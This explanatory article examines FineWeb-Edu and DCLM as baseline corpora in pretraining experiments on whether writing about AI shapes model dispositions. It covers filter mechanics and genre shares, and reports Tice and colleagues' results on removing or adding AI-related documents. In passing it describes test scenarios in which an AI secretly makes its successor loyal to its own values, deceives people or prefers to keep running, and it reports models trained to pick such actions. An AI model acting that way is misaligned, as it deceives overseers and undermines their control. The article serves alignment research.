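# FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as control corpora in pretraining experiments on model dispositions

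## Pretraining corpora, quality filters and experiments on dispositions

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are two large public collections of English web text for training language models. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb-Edu, and a consortium of universities, companies and research institutes released DCLM. Both start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and keep only the small part that a quality filter, an automatic classifier, rates as useful for training. Their developers wanted models that score well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Safety researchers have since used the two collections as the fixed background text in experiments on whether the text a model trains on affects how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives people or resists shutdown. The choice of background text affects what these experiments can show.

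### From web text to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters on a huge body of text so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimises the sum of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. This sum has no term for truth or good conduct, so the same calculation applies to a chemistry textbook and a story about a murderous computer.

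Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. They then use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more probable, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

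Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes that it cover any phase between the two, typically on a more specialised dataset that is smaller than the pretraining set and larger than the post-training set. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), midtraining keeps the next-token objective, whereas post-training adopts its own objectives, so a midtrained model is still a base model. The amount of data varies widely. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for midtraining, after 500 billion for pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports 500 billion for the midtraining of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models alone. In each case, midtraining is a comparatively short last stage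 of base-model training on selected data.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that defines a system as capable of X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A disposition is how the system tends to act when it has a choice. Researchers who measure dispositions often call them "propensities", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do.

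Propensities need a different mathematical model from abilities. In the usual statistical model of test performance, the chance of success rises with ability. Risk aversion doesn't work that way, because a system can fail by being too reckless or too cautious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives success a high probability only inside a band, with the chance falling to about one half at either edge, and recovers the ordinary ability model as a special case. In its experiments, differences in propensity between systems of similar capability produced predictable differences in performance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that safety propensity was largely decoupled from general capability and that smarter models were not inherently safer under pressure.

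A model's disposition can also change while its knowledge stays the same. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules, and continued the training of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about it. They then fine-tuned the model on dispatch decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, the team replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13%. In ordinary chat, the two models knew the charter's clauses about equally well and endorsed them about equally often.

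In pretraining experiments, where the models are small, the measurement is usually cruder. Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. In one, the model under test has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned action, and random guessing gives 50%. As the team points out, these questions measure the model's propensity to choose misaligned actions, and do not test it carrying them out. If a model cannot follow a question, its choice is not evidence of its disposition. The team mixed a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining to make the format familiar.

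### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The experiments responded to a concern about the training text. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. The web contains a lot of writing about AI with bad goals, from science fiction to technical papers on scheming AI.

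Under the proposed mechanism, the model picks up statements about AI systems during pretraining, and out-of-context learning lets facts from one kind of document influence its behaviour in quite different settings. Post-training, or just a prompt, then identifies the model as an AI assistant, and its most probable continuation draws on what the corpus associated with AI systems. If the corpus mostly shows them lying or seizing control, those actions become more probable. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the resulting distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour in a base model conditioned to act as a particular persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a related account, in which pretraining produces a large repertoire of simulated characters and post-training assembles the assistant from pieces of them.

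One LessWrong commenter, Raemon, expected a sufficiently competent system to rediscover deception by itself, whatever its developers left out of the corpus. TurnTrout replied that this misreads the claim, which is about whether training on text saying that AI deceives makes a model more inclined to deceive, not whether the model knows that deception exists. Bronson Schoen questioned the evidence. The original essay had cited an influence analysis, a method for estimating which training documents contributed most to a given output. For a completion in which an AI preferred to keep running, the top document was a script featuring HAL 9000, but Schoen pointed out that the second-ranked document was a passage about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it. If a model can learn to prefer survival from ordinary fiction, removing only the writing about AI leaves part of the source in place.

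The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks pretraining has some effect on a model's alignment but that post-training matters much more. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner describing the phenomenon as still "pretty hypothetical". When a commenter suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI, Turner replied that quite similar evidence already existed. He would rather see someone mix such text at random into a pretraining corpus and check whether the effect stayed strong.

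### The experiment and its control

To run that test, the experimenter trains one model, the control, on a baseline corpus B. A second model trains on the same corpus with a set of documents D added or taken out. Both go through the same post-training, if there is any, and answer the same questions. Writing m for the misalignment rate, the effect of adding D is

Δ(D, B) = m(B + D) − m(B).

The subtraction credits the whole difference to D, which is fair only if nothing else differs between the two models.

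Capabilities research had already established how to isolate the effect of training data. In *DataComp-LM*, which introduced DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers compared training sets using models with different architectures, compute budgets and settings, which made it unclear whether better data explained a better score. They therefore fixed the training recipe at each model size. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) also trained models that were identical apart from their data. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models on different random samples of it, with different random starting values, and averaged the scores because results vary between runs on the same kind of data.

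Experiments on dispositions also need a control model that gets the same amount of training, because a model that trains on extra documents trains for longer, and any further training changes a model somewhat. Baines and colleagues accounted for this by giving their control model the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

Removing documents is harder than adding them, because removal leaves a gap in the training data. Tice and colleagues filled it by resampling pages from the text they had kept, so their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which only 453.5 billion were unique. Its training data therefore differs from the control's in how often some pages appear as well as in which pages are missing. Minder and colleagues, using a different public mixture called Dolma 3, left harmful documents in place and turned off learning on them. Every batch then contains the same text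 as the control's, but the filtered model learns from 27.6 billion fewer tokens, 5.5% of the total. Both mismatches seem small next to the differences these studies look for.

Document order and chance can also affect the results. A single run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre processor, and they did not have the compute to repeat any run with a new random seed. Their control reused a checkpoint from an earlier project, and the models that saw added documents throughout pretraining received the data in a different order. The error bars come from eight rewordings of the test prompt, so they measure sensitivity to phrasing but not how much a second model trained on identical text would differ. A gap of a few points is therefore hard to interpret, but a gap of thirty is much less so.

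Even with a flawless control, Δ depends on the corpus B as well as on the documents D, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding D to that particular corpus.

### Why the baseline is so often FineWeb-Edu or DCLM

Experiments on dispositions use quality-filtered corpora mostly because training is expensive. Li and colleagues give a figure of 26 H100 hours for their smallest standard training run, a model with 412 million parameters, and 7,300 for their largest, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens. An experiment on dispositions needs at least two such models, preferably several, and each must be competent enough to follow a scenario, so researchers want as much competence per token as possible.

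Both corpora deliver that. The usual yardstick is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Penedo and colleagues reached 33.6% after only 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a score for which the next-best public corpus needed about 300 billion. In the tests of Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% after 280 billion tokens of DCLM and 37.3% after the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. With 2.6 trillion tokens, DCLM brought a model of that size to 63.7%, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had trained on 15 trillion. (Scores from the two papers don't compare directly. At 140 billion tokens, the second team's FineWeb-Edu model had only 26.3%, below the first team's much smaller model at 38 billion, and the teams used different evaluation software.)

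The corpora's openness matters as much as their scores. Hugging Face published FineWeb-Edu under a permissive licence, with its processing code and the models from its trials. DCLM's corpus, code and models are also public. An experimenter can search every page, count the ones that mention AI, delete them, and publish both versions for others to check. This is impossible with Llama or Mistral models because their developers have not released the training sets.

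### A control that someone has already edited

Both corpora are filtered, which complicates their use as controls. FineWeb-Edu holds the 1.3 trillion tokens, out of FineWeb's 15 trillion, that a classifier judged educational, and DCLM keeps the 10% of documents that a different classifier scored highest. Both teams set their thresholds by benchmark results, and neither tested how the resulting models act when they have a choice. Li and colleagues list safety among the things their evaluations leave out. They found that the ranking of corpora by test scores at small scale predicts the ranking at 7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.885 and 0.919, but there is no reason to assume that dispositions follow the same pattern.

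A corpus that the experimenter has left unchanged is still far from a natural sample of the web. Tice and colleagues call their control model "Unfiltered", which is accurate with respect to their own topic filter for AI-related text, but the 500 billion tokens it was pretrained on had already passed DCLM's quality filter. If that filter removed much of the fiction and forum discussion in which people imagine AI misbehaving, the control's corpus contained a smaller share of the suspected cause than the open web does.

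An experimenter who adds machine-written stories to a filtered corpus such as FineWeb-Edu or DCLM has to decide whether to run them through the same quality classifier. Without filtering, the model trained on the stories differs from the baseline both in the stories' subject and in having seen a kind of page that the baseline excludes. With filtering, the classifier may discard the texts being tested.

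Headroom is the distance between the control's score and the end of the scale towards which the documents push it, and it limits how large an effect an experiment can show. If a control picks the misaligned action in 10% of scenarios, the added documents can lower that rate by at most ten points, however good they are. The same documents might lower the rate by thirty points in a baseline trained on less selectively filtered text.

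Results obtained on either corpus may not hold for a commercial mixture, meaning the undisclosed or partly disclosed pretraining data of a company's production model. Penedo and colleagues describe data curation as a closely guarded trade secret, and Baines and colleagues expect that their methods, though built on the best public information, do not accurately represent current practice at the leading companies. An effect measured on DCLM could shrink or grow in a mixture with more books, code and conversation, and researchers outside those companies cannot rerun the comparison on the companies' data.

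## How FineWeb-Edu and DCLM choose pages, and which kinds of writing they lose

For both corpora, fixed rules first remove web pages that are not in English, too short or too repetitive, and a classifier then scores the rest. The rules are similar, but the classifiers differ enough that the two corpora contain very different amounts of fiction, personal writing and argument.

### FineWeb-Edu's filter

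FineWeb, the parent corpus of FineWeb-Edu, draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and applied existing quality and repetition filters, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and layout rules reduced it to 15 trillion. One layout rule discards any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Poems, song lyrics and chat logs often have such short lines, so the rule may have removed some of them, but the team reported only how many tokens it removed, not which genres.

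The team then had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 snapshot for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Llama scored each page from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion the page met. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the second for covering such a topic, even superficially or in a disorganised way. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth is for pages resembling a textbook chapter or tutorial, at a level no higher than grade school, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material with nothing complex or non-educational in it. The team set the level this low to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

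Because FineWeb was far bigger than this sample, the team trained a small substitute for Llama. An existing embedding model turns a page d into a list of numbers e(d), and linear regression finds weights w and a constant b that bring

score(d) = w · e(d) + b

as close as possible to Llama's grade. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. It rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more, so a raw score of 2.5 is enough. On the held-out pages the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision (how many of the accepted pages Llama had also passed) with recall (how many of the pages Llama passed the classifier accepted). A fair number of pages therefore end up on the wrong side of the line even by Llama's own grades.

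The cut-off of 3 kept 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 keeps about 36%, or 5.4 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it best balanced scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning with scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday description.

FineWeb-Edu has also grown since its release, so two experiments that both report a FineWeb-Edu baseline may have used text from different years. The version in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) ended with a crawl from October 2024, while *EngGPT2* (2026) used snapshots from 2021 to 2025.

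### DCLM's filter

Li and colleagues started from every Common Crawl snapshot before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Filtering with fixed rules borrowed from RefinedWeb, an earlier public corpus, left 19.9% of the documents, and removing duplicates left 13.7%. The classifier kept the top tenth of those, which is 1.4% of the original documents and about 3.8 trillion tokens.

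The classifier uses fastText, a library for sorting text quickly. It learns a vector v for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages the vectors over a page, and converts the result into a probability that the page belongs to the "good" class:

p(d) = σ( w · (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Nothing longer than a pair of words enters the calculation. A story in which a ship's computer deceives the crew and one in which it confesses could score almost the same, provided they use similar phrases.

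The DCLM team trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random pages from RefinedWeb. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes these examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The DCLM filter therefore ranks a web page by how closely its wording resembles an AI assistant's output.

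The OpenHermes and Reddit examples gave the highest test scores, averaging 41.0 over 22 tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Using Wikipedia as the good text gave 35.7, and a mixture modelled on GPT-3's sources gave 37.5. Keeping 15% or 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the average to 39.8 and 38.7, respectively. Li and colleagues also found that a filter built on instruction data did not reduce the gains from later instruction tuning. In a disposition experiment, however, DCLM is already a corpus of assistant-like prose before anyone adds or removes a document, and the control model is trained on it.

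### How filtering changes a genre's share

Suppose a genre makes up a share s of a pool of N tokens. A filter keeps a fraction k_g of the genre and a fraction k of the whole pool. The filtered corpus then has kN tokens, of which s × k_g × N belong to the genre, so the genre's new share is

s′ = s × k_g / k.

A filter reduces a genre's share of the corpus only when it keeps a smaller fraction of that genre than of all pages. If a genre makes up 2% of the pool, and a filter keeps 2% of that genre and 8% of all pages, the genre's share falls to 2% × 2/8 = 0.5%. The filter removes 98% of the genre, but the share falls only to a quarter of its original value because the filter also removes most other text. If the filter instead kept 20% of the genre, it would remove 80% of that writing, but the genre's share would still become two and a half times as large.

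These experiments usually depend on a genre's share of the corpus, because they train every model on a fixed number of tokens. A 500-billion-token training run includes 10 billion tokens from a genre with a 2% share and 2.5 billion from one with a 0.5% share. Repeated text counts toward these shares. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years can appear several times. In DCLM, removing exact copies across the whole corpus would leave about 2 trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens, and removing near-copies as well would leave about 1 trillion. One widely copied essay on the dangers of AI can therefore take up as many tokens as dozens of obscure ones.

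### Measured changes in topic and format

Wettig and colleagues made the best direct comparison of the two quality classifiers. They sorted web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each, using small classifiers trained on a sample labeled by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They ran both quality classifiers on 200 billion tokens of cleaned, deduplicated text from DCLM's collection and, for each one, kept the 30 billion tokens (15%) it ranked highest. Both quality classifiers scored the same pages, so crawl dates and cleaning rules cannot explain the differences between their selections.

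The table gives the shares of the formats and topics most relevant to dispositions. The last two columns use the formula above, rearranged as k_g = k × s′/s, with k = 15%.

| Kind of writing | Share before | After FineWeb-Edu classifier | After DCLM classifier | Kept by FineWeb-Edu classifier | Kept by DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 10% | 43% |
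| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Topic: games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 3% | 24% |
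| Topic: social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4% | 14% |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 58% | 31% |

Relative to the cleaned web, the FineWeb-Edu classifier cuts creative writing's share of tokens by about a third, while the DCLM classifier nearly triples it. Quality filtering therefore does not seem to leave a DCLM control short of stories. However, the creative writing category also includes poems and song lyrics, and the figures do not show how much of the increase is stories.

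First-person writing remains common under both classifiers. Personal blogs, which Wettig and colleagues define as individuals relating their experiences and opinions, fall from 22.9% to 16.2% under FineWeb-Edu's classifier and rise to 26.0% under DCLM's, and they remain the largest single format in both cases. FineWeb-Edu's losses are clearer by topic. Writing about family, friends and relationships drops from 4.8% to 1.3%, so the remaining bloggers are probably writing about health, history or science more often than about their own lives.

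Forum arguments follow the same pattern as fiction. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections and discussion forums into one format because language models could not reliably tell them apart. That format loses nearly half its share under the FineWeb-Edu classifier and grows by half under DCLM's. The Reddit posts among DCLM's good examples may contribute to that growth. Question-and-answer forums, a separate and much smaller format, gain share under both classifiers.

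These figures are an imperfect guide to the published corpora. The experiment kept 15% of the text, whereas FineWeb-Edu keeps 8.7% of its own pool and DCLM keeps 10%. A stricter cut would probably push most genres further in the same direction, but Wettig and colleagues did not measure this. Their "before" column also describes text that had already passed the fixed rules, so it leaves out any fiction or forum posts those rules removed. The labels also contain errors. On pages where the large Llama model was confident, the small format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time on average and 80.5% in the worst category. These errors hardly matter for personal blogs, but a small fraction of pages mislabelled from larger categories could noticeably change the share of a genre at 1.9%, though probably not enough to turn a threefold increase into a loss.

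Genre shares are also less informative about DCLM than about FineWeb-Edu. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on pages drawn at random to match the topic and format proportions that each quality classifier produces. These proportions alone recovered 84% of the classifier's gain on nine benchmarks for FineWeb-Edu and 35% for DCLM, which suggests that DCLM's classifier works mainly by choosing particular pages within each genre. It kept about 43% of the creative writing in the pool, but it is unknown whether stories about treacherous machines are more or less common in that 43% than in the discarded 57%.

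Two other analyses by Penedo and colleagues agree with the table. First, they grouped 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu into topic clusters. Education and history grew most in the filtered corpus, while entertainment, film, theatre, business and travel shrank. Second, they compared models trained on the two corpora by perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Reddit text, perplexity was 23.8 for the FineWeb model and 29.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. It rose from 33.9 to 42.9 on a forum from the "manosphere", a loose network of men's sites hostile to feminism. On books it rose only from 22.1 to 24.0, and on academic papers it fell from 12.2 to 10.2. Perplexity is only indirect evidence about the corpus, but the FineWeb-Edu model was most likely trained on much less forum talk and only slightly less text from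 books.

The missing text may affect how well a model handles social situations. In tests by Wettig and colleagues, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 47.9% on Social IQa, a set of questions about how people act and react. A model trained on random pages from the same pool scored 49.9%, and one trained on DCLM's selection scored 50.7%. Gaps this small between individual models are weak evidence. But the scenarios in disposition tests are also about how one party treats another, so a control model trained on little everyday social writing could be worse at following them.

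### What the scoring prompt suggests, and what audits of filters add

FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt supports three plausible predictions about what the filter removes, though nobody appears to have measured any of them. A short story about a rogue computer should score no more than one or two points because it introduces no concept from a school curriculum. A long forum essay on how an AI might deceive its developers should fail as too advanced for grade school, and a comment thread arguing about the essay should score even lower.

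The prompt's wording only partly predicts which kinds of writing the filter keeps. The team wrote the prompt to mark down complex material so that technical pages wouldn't dominate, yet academic writing grew from 2.7% to 9.7% of the text in the experiment by Wettig and colleagues. The prompt doesn't reward storytelling, but creative writing kept two thirds of its share. The small classifier works only from a numerical summary of each page, and what it learned from Llama's grades overlaps only partly with the wording of the five criteria. The prompt's bias against entertainment and chat is clear in the data, but its effect on technical and literary writing about AI can't be worked out from the wording.

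A page's presentation affects its FineWeb-Edu score, as does its subject matter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and scored them again. About 7% of the documents went from failing the FineWeb-Edu classifier to passing it. The classifier could therefore keep an encyclopedia-style text about dangerous AI and exclude a rant that makes the same claims. If so, FineWeb-Edu's filtering affects the tone in which an idea appears in a control model's training data, as well as how often it appears.

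*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited a different kind of filter. It tested two word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language on sentences mentioning gender or regional origin from about 100,000 Common Crawl documents. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That percentage is rough, since there were only two annotators and their agreement was moderate, but it is well above half.

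These removal rates do not describe FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb filters adult content by web address, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic pages remain. For DCLM, Li and colleagues leave toxicity filtering to future work. The audit matters more for experiments whose baseline comes from a corpus that does use such filters, such as C4, which uses the list of sexual terms, or Dolma, which uses one of the toxicity classifiers. The control's training data would then contain fewer personal accounts by people from the over-flagged groups, in addition to any loss from a quality filter. The audit does not report shares by genre, so it cannot show how much fiction or forum text these filters remove.

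### Two different controls

Switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM changes the kinds of writing the control model is trained on, as well as its test scores. In the 15% selections, DCLM's classifier keeps about four times as much creative writing as FineWeb-Edu's, nearly three times as much comment and forum text, more than five times as much writing on entertainment, and almost eight times as much on games. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps twice as many encyclopedia-style articles and nearly twice as much writing on science and technology.

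Adding the same number of tokens therefore changes the two corpora by different amounts. At the shares in the table, 500 billion training tokens would include about 6.5 billion tokens of creative writing if drawn from FineWeb-Edu and about 27 billion if drawn from DCLM. Adding 5 billion tokens of machine-written stories about AI would increase the creative writing by about 77% in FineWeb-Edu and about 19% in DCLM. It is an open question whether a model's dispositions depend on the stories' share of all tokens or their share of creative writing. If the share of creative writing matters, the stories should have more influence in FineWeb-Edu, which has less fiction of its own.

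Some developers combine the filters, which gives a third possible baseline. *IMU-1* (2026) trained on DCLM-edu, which is DCLM filtered again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, using a cut-off of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the next. The share formula applies once for each filter. If the FineWeb-Edu classifier reduced the share of creative writing in DCLM by the same proportion as in the original pool, that share would fall from 5.4% to about 3.7%. It may not, because the stories that DCLM's classifier selects are already an unusual sample, so the actual share in DCLM-edu would need to be counted separately.

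DCLM and FineWeb-Edu also differ in their crawl dates, which affects what they contain about AI. DCLM's pages stop at the end of 2022, about a month after the release of ChatGPT. Its writing about AI is almost entirely older material, such as science fiction, research and news from before most people had used a chatbot, and speculation about machines that did not yet exist. FineWeb-Edu continues into 2024 or 2025, depending on the version, and can include reports of how real assistants behaved, people's accounts of using them, and text that assistants wrote. A control model trained on DCLM therefore gets much text about imagined AI systems and very little about products like the one that post-training will turn it into.

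Tice and colleagues flagged 9.30% of their DCLM text as AI-related, but no equivalent count for FineWeb-Edu appears to have been published. The table doesn't provide one either, because Wettig and colleagues have no category for AI. They file each page under its main subject, so writing about AI is scattered across science and technology, software, entertainment, games, politics and other topics. The FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of some of these topics and lowers the share of others. Technical explanations of machine learning probably became more common, since the share of science and technology pages nearly quadrupled, while discussion of killer robots in films and games probably became rarer, so the total share of writing about AI could have risen or fallen.

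The two corpora could contain the same percentage of AI discourse and still give a model different material, if one had mostly lecture notes and the other mostly stories and arguments. Measuring the difference would require running the same AI-discourse classifier on the cleaned pool and on each filtered corpus, then sorting the flagged pages by format. This would give k_g for AI discourse under each quality filter, with separate values for fiction, forum arguments and technical writing.

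## Removing and adding writing about AI on a DCLM baseline

Nobody appears to have measured how much writing about AI gets through DCLM's classifier relative to the web, but Tice and colleagues tested how the writing that remains affects a model's choices. They trained a family of models on DCLM text, removed writing about AI for some, added machine-written documents about AI for others, and compared how often each model picked the misaligned action. They posted a first version in December 2025, published the paper in January 2026 and revised it in February. The baseline and several findings changed between versions.

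### The models and the questions

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of deduplicated DCLM, in passages of at most 2,048 tokens. Midtraining used another 50 billion tokens, in passages of up to 16,384. These comprised 25 billion tokens of long DCLM documents, 24 billion from a separate training mixture called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. About 95% of the control's training text had passed DCLM's quality filter. The team estimated that each model cost about $35,000 from start to finish.

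Of the 4,174 test scenarios, 2,671 are based on articles: the *AI 2027* scenario, blog posts by Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research, essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and podcast transcripts. The other 1,503 are based on ten chapters of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The team later wrote training documents from the article scenarios only, so the textbook scenarios test whether an effect extends to situations the documents don't describe.

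Each prompt to a base model opens by stating that the model is an artificial intelligence. The team averaged every score over eight prompts, made up of four wordings with the two options in both orders. Order matters because small models often favour one position, and a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% whatever its disposition. Of the base models, the control favoured one position most strongly.

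The team checked the questions by running them on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. It picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to choose as a misaligned AI would. The intended answer is therefore nearly always clear, though a few items are debatable. In one, a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing the model's replies, and the answer key counts it as misaligned to obey an order to keep those instructions confidential.

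### The topic filter

The team removed writing about AI using lists of 685 terms in nine categories. They removed any document that contained one of 221 terms. These include the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, AI safety organisations and AI companies, and general vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other 464 terms count only in pairs. The team removed a document if it contained both one of 128 terms for an intelligent machine, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 terms with threatening associations, such as "deceives", "dangerous" or "extinction". The two terms can appear anywhere in the document and need not refer to each other, so the filter would remove a gardening newsletter that mentioned a robot mower and a dangerous weed.

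These rules favour recall (the share of targeted documents that the filter catches) over precision (the share of caught documents that were targets). The team labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed an AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people. It designed the lists to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The final lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

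Recall was perfect on the 230 labelled documents but could be much lower on the whole corpus. The labelled documents came mainly from DCLM pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of AI safety writing, where the listed words are most common. The lists could miss a story about a treacherous machine that has an invented name and is never called a robot or an AI, and the check on the labelled documents would not necessarily show this.

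The low precision has a larger effect on what the experiment compares. Flagged documents mostly covered science, software, ecology, and military and government subjects. One was a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of AI in the US Department of Defense, and another was a podcast transcript that was partly an advertisement for a networking course. The filter therefore removed ordinary technical writing, neutral news and some unrelated pages along with the stories of dangerous machines. The difference between the filtered model and the control reflects all of these removals, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing hostile portrayals of AI.

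Text resampled from the retained data replaced what was removed, so the 500 billion pretraining tokens include only 453.5 billion unique ones, and roughly a tenth of the retained text occurs more than once. In midtraining, 46.6 billion of the 50 billion tokens were unique. Removing text did not noticeably weaken the model, which averaged 0.48 on seven standard capability tests after post-training, compared with 0.49 for the control.

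### The added documents

To make each added document, the team gave a language model one article question, the action that the AI in the scenario takes, and the action it rejects. They told the model to explain, in a given format, why the AI acted as it did, why it would not take the alternative, and how its preferences shaped the decision, without repeating the answer options word for word. The formats included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other.

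The two sets together contain almost 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, which the team estimates would cost $4,000 to $8,000 to generate. For each article question, each set has about 2,800 documents, or about two million tokens, that describe the situation in the question and give an answer.

In the main experiment, the documents made up about 1% of each training stage, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The topic filter had removed about nine times as much pretraining text as the documents added. The team also trained two variants to test whether the documents could be added later. One model received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. Another received the same 500 million after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining split equally between the documents and repeated midtraining text.

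### Results before post-training

The table gives each base model's misalignment rate. The team calls DCLM "Unfiltered" without the topic filter and "Filtered" with it.

| Baseline corpus | Added documents | When added | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfiltered" | none | – | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | none | – | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| "Unfiltered" | aligned | throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
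| "Unfiltered" | aligned | midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| "Unfiltered" | aligned | after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Filtered | aligned | throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Filtered | aligned | midtraining only | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Filtered | aligned | after midtraining | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| "Unfiltered" | misaligned | throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| "Unfiltered" | misaligned | midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
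| "Unfiltered" | misaligned | after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Removing writing about AI lowered the rate by 13.8 points on the article questions and 17.9 on the textbook questions. Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered it by 35.5 and 33.7 points. The main result in the abstract that Tice and colleagues submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, is the fall from 45% to 9% on the article questions. The effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions, for which no documents existed, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

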